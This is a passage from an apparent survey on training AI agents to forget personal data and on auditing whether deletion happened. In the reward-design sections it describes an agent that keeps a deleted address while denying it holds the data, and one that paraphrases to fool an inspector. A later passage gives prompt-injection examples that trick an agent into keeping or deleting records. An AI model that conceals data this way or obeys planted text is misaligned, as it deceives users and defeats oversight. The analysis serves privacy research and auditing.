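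In Yan and colleagues' examples, training made the manager delete less. When a man who had adopted a dog named Buddy later adopted another, Scout, the untrained manager treated this as a contradiction and deleted the entry about Buddy. The trained one updated the entry to include both dogs. In another conversation, a woman who loves turtles mentioned that she was allergic to them, and the untrained manager deleted three entries, including one about her fondness for turtles. This training is valuable against over-deletion, but it doesn't teach the manager anything about privacy.

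Forgetting what is no longer useful sometimes also protects privacy. Under the labelling instructions in *SLICE-Mem* (2026), a message is worth storing only if it may help beyond the next few minutes, and details that serve only the current order, such as its pickup or delivery, are excluded. A model trained on those labels might well drop the bank's confirmation code, but it would probably keep the home address, which is useful for every later order.

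### Putting a price on storage

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, give the agent a fixed budget of tokens and write out what each decision costs. With their default weights, the reward at each step is

r = 4·hit + 64·full − store − 12·miss − 6·reacquire − 6·stale

Here "hit" is the number of needed evidence tokens still in memory, and "full" is 1 if the memory holds everything needed to answer the current question and 0 otherwise. "Store" is the number of tokens kept. "Miss" counts needed tokens that the agent dropped, "reacquire" counts those it can fetch again with extra work, and "stale" counts tokens from outdated entries that the agent used.

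Take a 10-token note about the user's penicillin allergy. If a question needs exactly this note, keeping it earns 40 + 64 − 10 = 94, and dropping it costs 120 + 60 = 180. If the question doesn't need it, keeping it costs 10. With p as the probability that the question needs the note, keeping it pays when

274p > 10(1 − p)

or when p is above about 3.5%, assuming there is room in the budget. A 10-token door code gets exactly the same threshold, because no term in the reward depends on the harm a thief could do with an entry. Adding one would be easy. If holding a secret cost a further 100 points per step, the threshold would rise to 110/284, or about 39%.

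Instead of training on this reward, Kang and colleagues train a small network to predict whether each entry will serve as evidence for the current question, then keep the highest-ranked entries that fit. Training on the reward would be hard because a missing answer can result from several earlier deletions, and trying every subset of 50 entries would take about 10^15 trials. With a budget of 128 tokens on LoCoMo, their method kept 56.1% of the needed evidence, compared with 40.1% for their best hand-written formula and 9.8% for keeping the most recent entries. A formula that included a language model's ratings of importance kept only 10.0%, apparently because the model gave high ratings to whatever was generally memorable, such as an emotional event. Such ratings may therefore be a poor guide to what the user will need.

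Dropping an entry here means removing it from a working store. The full history remains, so the agent can fetch dropped evidence again. If the entry is about someone in hiding, dropping it does not delete the information.

### Agents that learn to delete from task success

Some systems treat forgetting as an ordinary action and learn its value from task success. In *Memory as a Controlled Process*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a controller that chooses among several kinds of retrieval, merging entries, forgetting and doing nothing. The reward is 1 plus a speed bonus for a success, and −0.5 before any bonus for a failure. The controller initially gives forgetting a slightly negative value. Forgetting has no effect on memory systems that don't support it.

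Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that tidying the memory may help later tasks without being rewarded, because the controller credits each action only with the result of the current task. This problem is worse for privacy. Erasing an address can prevent a theft or a visit from a former partner, but no training episode includes those events, so the trainer has to add the benefit of preventing them to the reward explicitly.

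Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) went further in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* by removing the special memory tools. Their agent saves notes as ordinary files, using the shell commands that programmers use. They trained it on 12,800 episodes of shopping, software repair, research and building machine-learning models. During these episodes, parts of the earlier text disappear from the agent's context, but the files remain. The agent is rewarded for succeeding at the task.

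The trained four-billion-parameter model succeeded on 54.4% of test tasks, against 17.4% before training. An agent that learned to summarise its context reached 48.0%, and one with six dedicated memory tools reached 25.3%. The trained model depended on its files, since success fell by 14.1 percentage points when the researchers blanked them partway through an episode. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to use a memory well, and an agent with a shell already has a command for deleting files. But the memory in these experiments serves one user and lasts one episode, so the agent never has to decide what to keep after a task is finished. Free-form files would also make erasure harder to check, because the agent can write a user's address into any file, under any name.

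### A reward that inspects the store

To train for erasure, a developer would need a reward that falls when the data remain. The following one is an illustration and not a published result:

R = T − a·D − b·O

T is the share of later questions that the agent handles correctly, counting a refusal to reveal a forgotten fact as correct. D is the residue, the share of facts in the forget request that someone with full access to the store can still recover. D could follow the Forgetting Residue Score of Chen, Zhang and colleagues. O is over-deletion, and a and b are weights.

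Measuring D and O requires a control run of the same conversation without the forget request, as in the paired conversations of Xie and colleagues. D counts only facts that the control run stored. O is the share of other facts that survive in the control run but not in the run with the request. An agent that stored nothing would avoid both penalties, but it would fail later tasks, which would lower T.

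Suppose the user asks the agent to forget the address 14 Alder Street, and the memory also holds 20 unrelated facts. The agent is then asked five questions, one about the address and four about other facts. One policy deletes the address and every derived copy. Another keeps everything and replies that it has no address on file. The table gives the scores for these two policies and two less clear-cut ones, with a and b both set to 1.

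| Policy | Score from answers alone | Residue D | Over-deletion O | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the address and its copies | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Keeps the address and denies having it | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletes the address and loses one other fact that comes up | 0.8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Wipes the whole memory | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 |

A reward based only on the answers can't distinguish deletion from denial. In practice it may favour denial, because real deletion sometimes also removes a useful fact. In a GRPO group with two attempts of the third kind and two denials, for example, each deletion scores 0.8 and each denial 1.0 on the answers alone, which gives them advantages of −1 and +1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even this small difference pushes the agent towards lying about the data as strongly as a large one would. R reverses the signs, provided that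 a exceeds 0.25 in this example. That threshold is the 0.2 that each deletion loses on the answers plus its 0.05 penalty for over-deletion.

There is some evidence that training on outputs produces concealment. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues, in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024), fine-tuned models to withhold specified knowledge when the context calls for it. The models forgot up to 95% of what they should while retaining 80% of unrelated knowledge. The researchers found that the correct answer still formed in the middle layers and persisted until the last layer, where the models switched to "forgetting". This is acceptable for the study's purpose of keeping confidential facts from people without authorisation, but it wouldn't help a user who wants the data gone. The study also doesn't show what an agent with a delete tool would learn, because these models had no store to delete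 from.

An agent could also learn to evade an inspection of the store. Yan and colleagues rewarded the answering model with the judge's rating instead of exact matches. The judge's score rose from 57.5 to 63.6, but word overlap fell from 41.1 to 33.7 because the model wrote longer answers. An agent that loses reward whenever an inspector finds "14 Alder Street" could similarly learn to write "the house with the green door opposite the school". The inspector should therefore be a separate model that reads the whole store and tries to work out the address, rather than a search for the exact words.

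This makes training expensive. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether each fact worth storing is still in memory, and found it too expensive to check every fact after every session. Its measure also shows how current incentives favor keeping facts over deleting them. It counts how consistently a fact stays in memory for as long as the user needs it, so a system that never deleted anything could get a perfect score.

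### Training on privacy norms

Developers have begun to train models directly to protect privacy in what they disclose. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about whether a flow of information suits its setting, following Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. A later account of the work, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), says the training set had about 700 synthetic examples. Inappropriate disclosures fell substantially with little loss of usefulness. The improvement also carried over to PrivacyLens, a human-labelled test that covers assistants' actions as well as their answers, which is encouraging given that the training set was small and synthetic. However, a model that correctly leaves a diagnosis out of an email still has the diagnosis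 in its memory.

Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, survey 180 sources published up to 10 November 2026. One of them, PrivMeSA, comes closer to training what an agent remembers. It used GRPO to train a clinical model on 1,700 patients, with a reward that included the measured risk of disclosure. But after each consultation, a separate model with frozen weights writes the lessons to be stored, so the training doesn't affect the decision about what to keep. Another system, PrivAct, learned from examples of preferred behaviour, and its tests also measured disclosure during tasks. HealthJev controls which health details enter a user's memory, but only by screening them as they are written.

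No published study appears to use reinforcement learning to train an agent to decline to store a sensitive fact, or to delete one on its own initiative, and then check the agent's memory. The parts exist separately: policies that learn to delete, rewards for discretion, and tests that compare a run containing a forget request with a control.

Developers' written rules for their models leave a similar gap. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its 27 October version, says models should not give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online, and that what counts as private depends partly on context. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in its January version, lists privacy among the values Claude should weigh and says Claude should refuse to help a business collect its users' data illegally. These rules don't say when a model should leave a fact out of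 its memory or delete one.

Both documents also require honesty, which may matter more here. A model that keeps an address and denies having it breaks a rule its developer has published, even if the privacy rules don't cover the address. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganised its document in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency. The new version treats a user's instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what the user values, and those instructions would seem to include a request to forget. But such documents describe the behaviour developers want, and training can produce different behaviour.

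### Whether to rely on the model

A model that has learned to drop addresses and bank codes may not recognise a new kind of secret, such as the first name of a volunteer at a women's refuge. It is also likely to miss secrets about people other than the user. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work on assistants and privacy concentrated on the individual user and overlooked cases where a model receives one person's data through somebody else.

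Later training can also undo earlier training. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) finds that apparently harmless fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to judge what is appropriate to share. In one example, a model fine-tuned to be more helpful discloses details of an inheritance dispute from its memory during a visa application, without being asked. Lin, Wang and Zhang report that filtering the training data and mixing in other material repaired only part of the damage. A provider that updates its model every few weeks would have to retest the forgetting after each update.

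An agent that decides for itself what to delete can also be tricked into keeping data it should delete or deleting data it should keep. The former partner could use the user's unlocked tablet to write, "I've moved back, so please keep the old address." Text on a malicious web page could get the agent to delete payment records by describing them as sensitive data. Training on such tricks would probably help the agent resist the ones in the training set, but it might not help with others.

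Training an agent to forget is largely not worth the trouble when software can enforce the policy, as with a delete button or an expiry date. Software is also easier to test than a disposition, but it can still be unreliable. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) measured how much commercial agents still revealed after a complete deletion of their memories. In one of its two set-ups, ChatGPT leaked 26.7% of the time, Claude 0.6% and Gemini not at all. In the other, ChatGPT's rate was 14.5%, and all the other agents leaked something too.

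The better reply to the sceptic is that software can't delete information until it has been identified, and often only a language model can identify it. Pattern matching can find "14 Alder Street", but it can't detect that "I can hear the school bell from my bed" gives away where someone in hiding lives, or that the same sentence is harmless from a guesthouse owner who advertises the address. Goel and colleagues faced this problem when they wrote the policy for their retrieval check. It lists medical, financial and location details, among others, as "contextual examples, not category bans", and leaves the decision to a language model.

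Indiscriminate rules can also make an agent complete far fewer tasks. Lin, Wang and Zhang describe MemJoin, a test in which a secret emerges only when an agent combines several records. In one of the memory systems tested, masking every value in the retrieved records reduced disclosure from 13.9% to zero, but it also reduced task completion from 20.2% to 5.2%. Removing only the clues that link the records reduced disclosure to 5.6% and task completion to 19.2%.

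A developer could use one model for the task and train another only to flag entries for deletion, such as those that reveal where the user lives. Software would delete the entries and send the confirmation message. The trainer could compare the flags with labelled examples, and training would not reward the flagging model for denying that it holds the data, because nobody would ask it. The model would still make mistakes, and it would still read text that an attacker may have written. The developer could limit the damage by requiring the user to approve the deletions the model proposes, and by not letting the model cancel deletions the user has already confirmed.

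## Testing from outside whether an agent has forgotten

When the user in hiding approves the deletion of her address, the provider's software reports that the address is gone. Neither she nor an auditor (anyone outside the provider who checks deletions) can look into the provider's storage. They can only question the agent and watch what it does. If they mention her real address while testing, they give it back to the system.

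An auditor can avoid this with canaries, like the made-up codes that Chen, Zhang and colleagues planted to test summaries. The auditor opens an account for a persona, an invented person with a job, a family and a four-digit door code. Posing as this person, the auditor uses the agent as a customer would and gives it the code so that a courier can deliver a desk. The auditor then deletes the code with the controls that every user has, waits, and opens a new session. There the auditor probes directly, by asking for the code, and indirectly, by setting a task that needs it, such as writing a note telling the cleaner how to get in. Indirect probes matter because a fact can still influence replies that never state it, as the user's city did in Ohrimenko's example.

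### What fifty canaries can show

Suppose the auditor opens 50 accounts and draws a different random code for each. However clever the agent is, any one guess at a random four-digit code is right with probability 1 in 10,000. If the provider erased all 50 codes and the agent guesses once per account, the chance of at least one correct guess is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50 ≈ 0.5%

So even one recovered code is strong evidence that something survived. The chance of two lucky guesses is about 1 in 80,000.

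Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. If the probes would recover a deleted code with probability p, they recover none of the 50 with probability (1 − p)^50. The largest p that still gives this outcome a 5% chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that the recovery rate is below about 5.8%. At that limit, a provider that handles a million deletions a year could still have about 58,000 failures. The auditor would need 299 canaries to bring the limit below 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%.

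The calculation assumes that the 50 deletions succeed or fail independently. If the auditor instead puts ten codes in each of five accounts and clears each account with one click, a failed deletion will probably leave all ten codes behind. The test then has five trials instead of 50, and finding no codes gives an upper limit of 45% on the failure rate.

Asking more questions also makes a lucky guess more likely. If the agent makes 20 independent guesses at each code, the chance that at least one is correct rises from 0.5% to 9.5%. Six-digit codes lower that chance to 0.1%.

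The test also requires the provider to treat the canaries like real data, which is harder to ensure. A new account with machine-speed typing and an odd set of facts is easy to recognise, and a dishonest provider could erase its data promptly while neglecting everyone else's. An auditor could make the canaries harder to recognise by asking a few hundred ordinary users to each add one invented fact to their real account and later delete that fact.

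### Questions that miss what is there

A probe may fail to recover a code that the system still holds. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, measured how often this happens. They gave a language model a memory containing a secret code, had the system copy its text into a summary, and then deleted only the original message, leaving the summary in place. With Qwen2.5-7B, one direct question recovered 68% of 200 codes, and 64% of another 200 that used unfamiliar names and templates. Matched agents that had never received the codes produced none in either set, so guessing can't explain the recoveries.

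An auditor also needs to know how often probes miss codes that survive. A quarter of the codes were split across separate records, and none of eight questioning strategies recovered any of them. Asking directly missed 9% of the other codes in one set and 15% in the other, even though the summary was in the model's context each time. If a probe finds only half of the surviving codes, the auditor's upper limit of 5.8% on recovery means an upper limit of 11.6% on survival. The auditor can estimate the miss rate by leaving some canaries undeleted and asking about those too. BEMULA's control conversations, which omit the forget request, serve this purpose.

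Part of a code can leak even when a test fails to recover the whole code. In a separate experiment, Saleh and colleagues stored each code as three labelled pieces with a public rule for joining them. With one question, they recovered between 62% and 99% of the codes, depending on the model and the set. When they left out one piece, no model produced a complete code, but the other two pieces still appeared in 66% to 100% of replies. A test that counts only exact matches as leaks would pass a reply that gave the street of the user in hiding but not her house number.

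A scoring error can hide a leak completely. Two other models, Mistral and Phi-3, scored zero in one test although about three quarters of their replies contained the code. The prompt asked for the answer in one field of a structured reply, but the scoring program read a different field. Once the fields matched, the scores rose to 72% and 75%.

Testing an account can also change what is stored in its memory. In 76 cases where Qwen revealed a code, the researchers compared what happened with and without saving it back to memory. In a later session, the model repeated the code in all 76 cases if the system had saved it, and in 64 if it hadn't. An auditor who questions the same account twice may therefore be recovering a copy that the first question created. Repeated questions also added little in these experiments. The first question produced 3,081 of the 3,088 recoveries, so testing more accounts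 would have been a better use of the auditor's time.

### An audit of five commercial agents

*FORGETMENOT* applied this kind of audit to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. In June and July 2026, it ran about 3,800 sessions with two personas, covering 83 attributes from passport numbers to favourite foods. In one set-up, the personas mentioned these details during ordinary tasks. In the other, they pasted in emails and documents containing words such as "remember" and asked for a summary or a rewrite.

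The researchers tested three memory settings: everything switched on, chat history deleted but saved memories kept, and both deleted. They asked directly for each attribute, set tasks that needed it, demanded that the agent urgently complete a sentence such as "my date of birth is", and invented scenarios in which someone claimed a right to know. They could not find everything with any single kind of question. For example, Copilot denied having a persona's birth date when asked directly but revealed it under pressure.

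When only saved memories were left, direct questions revealed far more than the pages on which agents display their memories to users. As a share of the 83 attributes, the gap averaged 21 percentage points in the ordinary chats and 26 with pasted text. In the ordinary chats, it ranged from zero for Claude to 35 points for Copilot, and neither Copilot nor Gemini displayed any memories. A user therefore can't confirm a deletion by checking that the entry has disappeared from the page.

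An auditor can also watch what an agent does. As a proof of concept, the researchers had Gemini write and send emails with its memory fully on, then checked them for details that nobody had mentioned in that session. The rate of leakage to recipients was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once, including a home address. An auditor who owns the receiving inbox could run the same test after a deletion.

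All five agents still leaked some information 48 hours after the researchers deleted both chat history and saved memories. The table shows the percentage of replies that revealed the correct value.

| Agent | Ordinary chats, direct questions | Ordinary chats, other probes | Pasted text, direct questions | Pasted text, other probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 6.4 | 28.3 | 9.9 |
| Gemini | 0.0 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
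| Copilot | 23.8 | 13.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Replika | 13.4 | 12.1 | 17.8 | 18.2 |

The 26.7% figure for ChatGPT covers only direct questions. Across all four kinds of probe, ChatGPT leaked an average of about 11.5% of the time in the ordinary chats and 14.5% with pasted text.

Some of these leaks could be lucky guesses. The researchers had a language model invent rare but plausible values and checked that another model rated them improbable. This works well for passport numbers but badly for marital status or alcohol use, which have only a few possible answers. A language model may also be fairly good at guessing what another model would rate as unusual. The study had no control accounts that had never received the values, so it could not measure guessing directly. The random identifiers were the best canaries in the study, but they were of little help because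 the agents rarely stored them.

Guessing probably doesn't explain most of the leakage, though. ChatGPT still revealed details that would be hard to guess, such as a persona's ulcerative colitis, estrangement from their parents and approval for an American work visa. Copilot's results also serve as a rough control. In the pasted-text set-up, deleting the saved memories cut its direct leakage from 33.3% to 1.9%, so guessing can hardly account for more than about 2% of the values. In the ordinary chats, the same deletion only cut leakage from 24.8% to 23.8%. Since both set-ups used the same attributes, the more likely explanation is that deletion worked in the pasted-text set-up but not in the ordinary chats.

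Slow deletion is harder to rule out. The researchers waited 48 hours to allow for delays that providers acknowledge, but OpenAI gives itself up to 30 days to delete some remembered information. ChatGPT's leaks show that deletion was incomplete after two days, and asking again after a month would have shown whether it ever finished. Gemini's leaks, by contrast, may include memories that the researchers had been unable to delete, because its option to delete all memories was unavailable and they could only follow Google's steps for deleting chats.

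The percentages for each agent come from just two personas, so they are too uncertain to rank the agents. The researchers used free accounts and had to leave out Grok because its bot detection blocked their software, which shows that a provider can prevent an outside audit without intending to.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

An agent may be unable to state a fact and still show traces of it. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, built a memory for the language model Gemma 3 that tracks which stored entries come from each exchange, so that a deletion can exclude them. The model then disclosed fewer deleted answers than when it was prompted to forget. But an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the exchange, so the forgetting was incomplete by the counterfactual standard. The deleted exchange may have influenced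 the entries that remained.

For a model's weights, the usual test of this kind is membership inference, which is meant to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the record, which is low when the model predicts the text well. Models usually predict text they trained on slightly better than similar text they didn't, so the test classifies the record as training data if the loss is below a threshold. But a conventional sentence also has a low loss, whether or not the model trained on it.

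Interpreting a test for whether a record was in the training data requires knowing how often it wrongly flags records outside the data and how often it misses records inside it. Researchers often combine these two error rates in a number called AUC, the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random outside one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test has an AUC of 1. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared tests on fine-tuned language models, and most standard tests had an AUC between 0.56 and 0.59. With the threshold set so that they wrongly flagged 10% of outside records, these tests found only about 14% to 18% of the training records.

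Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that the provider has and hasn't removed a user's March conversation from the weights. The auditor's test flags 16% of records that are still in the weights and 10% of records that aren't. An alarm raises the probability that the conversation is still there to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.10), or 62%. No alarm lowers it to 0.84/(0.84 + 0.90), or 48%, so either result is almost useless for judging a single user's case.

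The test can still catch a provider that ignores every deletion request. If 1,000 users asked for deletion and the provider did nothing, the test should flag about 160 of their records, compared with about 100 if the provider complied. Chance would shift the count of 100 by only about 10, so the difference is easy to see, provided that the records are independent and the 10% false-positive rate is correct for records of this kind.

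Stronger tests exist, but they take a lot of compute. One of them, LiRA, trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the suspect model resembles. No outside auditor could train dozens of reference copies of a frontier model. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) applied LiRA to models of up to a billion parameters. It worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. They found that attacks requiring less compute are brittle, and that their success can be close to arbitrary.

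Planting a canary is an easier way to get a known false-alarm rate. The auditor writes 10,000 sentences that differ only in the door code, plants one at random as the canary, and later ranks all of them by the model's loss. If the weights contain no trace of the canary, it is equally likely to have any rank, so it comes first by chance in one of 10,000 tests on average. But the auditor needs the model's probabilities as well as its words, and many providers don't reveal them. The auditor must also know that the provider originally trained on the account.

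Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. Xue and colleagues describe a model that met one criterion for unlearning but not another, and warn that providers may publish only the favourable results. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the tests and thresholds before seeing any results.

### How a provider can fake the answers

All the tests so far rely on what the provider's service returns, which the provider controls. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) show that a provider can fake forgetting with little effort. They worked with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of several classes, and two kinds of deletion request.

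When a request covers a whole class, such as every photo of one person, the provider can fake forgetting by retraining only the model's last layer. The model then gives confused answers about the class, but its earlier layers, which hold what it learned, stay the same. When the request covers individual photos, the provider can leave the model unchanged and add a filter that detects the deleted photos and returns the answers for similar photos the model never trained on. This adds one lookup per query.

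Zhou and colleagues tested these fakes with three checks, based on accuracy, membership inference with LiRA, and how the answers changed after the supposed deletion. The fakes passed in 97.0% of trials for whole classes and 97.7% for individual photos. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, 98.8% of the fakes for whole classes passed the accuracy check, compared with only 93.8% of the models that the researchers had really retrained. The fakes also passed the other two checks slightly more often than the retrained models did. Passing such a check is therefore no evidence of deletion if the provider might be cheating in this way.

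A cleverer statistic would not fix this. Let ε be the largest difference, for any one question, between the reply probabilities of an honest service and those of a faking one. After T questions, even with each question depending on the earlier replies,

|Pr[honest service passes] − Pr[faking service passes]| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T

With ε = 0.001 and 100 questions, the two pass rates can differ by at most 9.5 percentage points, however the replies are judged.

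Forgetting is probably harder to fake for an agent that converses. The gate for photos only has to recognise an exact file, but a user can ask about an address in many ways, or ask for something that depends on it. A filter broad enough to catch all these requests would also block harmless replies, which would increase ε. This is a good reason to use indirect probes, although nobody has yet shown how well they work against a provider that is trying to cheat.

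### Looking inside the model

Zhou and colleagues propose examining the model's internal activity instead of its answers. The auditor runs two versions of the model, from before and after the deletion, on the deleted pictures and on similar pictures that the provider was allowed to keep. For each picture, the check measures four kinds of change:

- whether the same internal units respond most strongly
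- how far the overall pattern of activity has shifted
- whether the picture still has the same nearest neighbours among a set of reference pictures
- how closely it still resembles reference pictures with its own label

Any further training changes a model somewhat, so the check tests whether the changes are concentrated on the deleted pictures. It shuffles the labels "deleted" and "kept" many times to measure how large a difference arises by chance. The model passes only if the difference exceeds this chance level on at least two of the four measures. Without the comparison to kept pictures, the check's accuracy in one test fell from 99.1% to 84.2% for whole classes and from 95.7% to 77.4% for individual pictures.

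The full check correctly accepted 98.9% of genuine deletions of whole classes and 94.9% of genuine deletions of individual pictures. It rejected 99.5% of fake deletions for whole classes and 99.8% for individual pictures. It also rejected most models that the researchers had simply trained further on the pictures to be forgotten. But a provider that removed only three quarters of the requested pictures still passed 84% of the time for whole classes and 65% for individual pictures.

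These results cover only image classifiers, and *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* leaves generative models to future work. The faked deletions in its experiments also didn't alter the model's internal activity. A provider that knows the four measures might train a model to change its activity on the deleted pictures while keeping the information. Zhou and colleagues argue that this would take more work than honest unlearning, because the provider would first need a properly unlearned model to imitate. That holds for cheating by imitation, but a provider could instead train the model to pass the four measures directly, which they didn't test. Even if internal activity changes, the information may remain, since fine-tuning can bring back facts that unlearning only hid.

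The auditor must also be able to see the model's internal activity as it runs, which few providers would allow. The check also assumes that the audited model is the one customers use. A provider could submit a model that has forgotten and keep serving the old one, unless it proves which model is running.

### Forged training records

Instead of submitting to tests, a provider could hand over a training log and show that it retrained the model without the user's data. Training proceeds in small steps, each of which uses a batch of examples:

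w_(t+1) = w_t − η · (average of ∇L(w_t, x) over the batch)

Here w_t is the list of weights before the step, ∇L(w_t, x) is the direction in which the loss on example x rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The log records the weights and the batch at each step. An auditor repeats the steps and checks that the results match the recorded weights to within a tolerance ε, which is necessary because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

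*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to fake a training log, called forging. Each training step updates the weights using only the batch's average gradient, and a different batch can have almost the same average. The provider can therefore keep the old model and replace each batch in the log that contained the deleted record with one that doesn't but leads to nearly the same weights. The log then describes training without the record, although the model is unchanged.

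They compare this to a castle built from toy bricks borrowed from friends. When one friend asks for a brick back, the builder paints another friend's brick to look like it, hands over the painted one and leaves the castle standing.

Large batches make forging easier because averages over more examples vary less. For random batches of b examples, the probability that a batch's step differs from the typical step by ε or more is at most σ²/(bε²), where σ² measures how much steps from single examples vary. Making batches ten times as large cuts this limit to a tenth. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues drew random batches of 1,000 and kept the one whose step was closest to the step they wanted to forge. The error was about 0.000001, and it stayed below 0.0001 even when they drew from only a sixtieth of the data.

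Forging training steps isn't worth the trouble for a small model. If the record appeared once in every pass through the data and the provider tries M batches for each step it forges, forging takes less computation than retraining only when M is smaller than the number of steps in a pass. With 60,000 digits and batches of 1,000, a pass has only 60 steps. But for a language model trained in a single pass of a million steps, trying 1,000 batches to forge one step would take a thousandth of the computation of retraining.

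Thudi and colleagues conclude that inspecting a model's weights, or a log of its weights, cannot prove that a provider unlearned a record, because training with or without that record could have produced the same weights. An auditor has to verify the process that produced them.

Later work found the threat to be more limited but did not refute the argument. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) measured how much the results differ when someone honestly repeats a training step on other hardware. Existing forgeries often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger than those differences, so an auditor could catch them by setting the tolerance close to ordinary rounding error.

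Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, asked how common suitable substitutes are. They consider all possible data points whose effect on the weights matches the deleted point's to within ε, and show that under fairly mild conditions the volume of this set shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values that describe a data point, such as its pixels, and r counts the directions in which changing the data barely changes the effect. If d − r is 20, a tolerance ten times as strict makes the limit on the volume ten billion times smaller. The result extends to batches. A forger is therefore very unlikely to come across a good substitute by chance and would have to construct one, and Dixit and colleagues argue that such data would look unlike ordinary data, so statistical tests on the claimed batches could expose it.

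The two positions are compatible because the outcome depends on ε. Thudi and colleagues could find substitutes among ordinary examples with a loose tolerance, but substitutes become extremely rare with a strict one. However, an auditor can apply a strict tolerance only with access to the original hardware and software, or something very close to them. The volume argument also treats data as continuous, like brightness in a photo, so its implications are less clear for text, where a forger chooses among separate words. Nobody appears to have tested the proposed detection method on the training log of a large language model.

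### Weighing a failure and a pass

A failed test is strong evidence that the agent has not forgotten if the canary was random. When an agent recites a six-digit code that the auditor chose at random and gave to nobody else, the provider can't attribute the answer to general knowledge or use a forged log to explain where the code came from. Correctly stating someone's marital status, or a single positive result from membership inference, is much weaker evidence, so the auditor needs many cases and a control group.

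The auditor can't tell from even a clear failure where the code survived or whether anyone meant to keep it. To narrow this down, the auditor can ask again with memory switched off. If the code still comes back, that points to the weights. The auditor can also repeat the test with untouched accounts after the provider's deadline for deletion. Most failures of this kind are probably bugs, such as a summary that nobody rebuilt, and an honest provider would want to know about them.

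How much a passed test proves depends mainly on whether the provider is honest. If it is, a test with 300 independent canaries, using probes that the auditor has already tried on undeleted data, can show that ordinary deletion rarely fails. A provider willing to cheat could get the same result by recognising the test accounts or filtering the agent's replies. It could also move the user's address to a database that the agent never reads, where no question to the agent would reveal it.

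## Proving deletion without showing the data

A provider could let an auditor read everything it stores, but this would expose every other customer's data, and the user's address too if it were still there. Cryptography and specialised hardware allow a provider to prove some facts about its storage without revealing the contents. No such proof can establish that the address is gone everywhere, because anyone who could read 14 Alder Street in March could have copied it to another disk without leaving a mark on the original.

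A provider can prove only narrower claims than full deletion, such as that a certain ciphertext has become unreadable or that a certain program handled the data. Such a proof helps the user more if it covers more of the path her data took.

### Destroying the key instead of the data

Encryption turns a text into ciphertext, which nobody can read without the key, a random number that is typically 256 bits long. If a provider encrypts each record before writing it to disk, it can later delete the record by destroying its key instead of searching terabytes of storage for copies. Every copy of the ciphertext then becomes unreadable, including those in old backups that are hard to edit.

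In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) tested this on agent memories. They planted invented secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations, had a language model write summaries and facts from them, and then requested deletion of the secrets. Next, they simulated a thief who had every file and all the current keys. In one run, ordinary deletion left all 35 secrets in the database file, because deleted rows stay there until new data overwrites them. Giving each record its own key solved that problem, but the model had already copied many secrets into summaries that had their own keys. In the largest run, the thief learned something about 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, and about 67 of the 71 when each record had its own key. For 60 secrets, a surviving note contained the exact text.

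Their system, Linera, makes the key of every derived copy depend on the keys of everything it came from:

k = F(S, t) for an original message

k = H(k_1, …, k_m, F(S, t)) for a derived copy

Here S is the memory's secret state and t is a random tag that identifies the record. F computes a key from the two, and H mixes several keys into one. The keys k_1 to k_m belong to all the texts in the model's context when it wrote the copy. To delete the address, the software changes S so that F no longer works for the address's tag. Nobody can then compute the key of the address, of a summary that drew on it, or of a profile that drew on the summary. The software doesn't have to find these copies, which is an advantage over following the arrows in a provenance graph.

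S can lose one key and keep the others because F produces keys from a tree. The root is a random number. Hashing it in two ways gives two branches, hashing each of those gives two more, and after 32 levels there are about 4.3 billion possible keys. To remove one key, the software discards the root and keeps only the 32 branches that lead away from the path to that key. These branches still produce all the other keys, and nobody can run the hashes backwards to recover the missing one. Each deletion adds at most 32 × 40 = 1,280 bytes to S.

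With Linera, the thief recovered none of the 71 secrets. With a version that needed less computation and linked each copy only to the three most similar texts in the context, the thief still learned the topic of 13.

The price is over-deletion. If a derived memory draws on f messages and the user deletes a random share p of all messages, the memory stays readable with probability of about

(1 − p)^f

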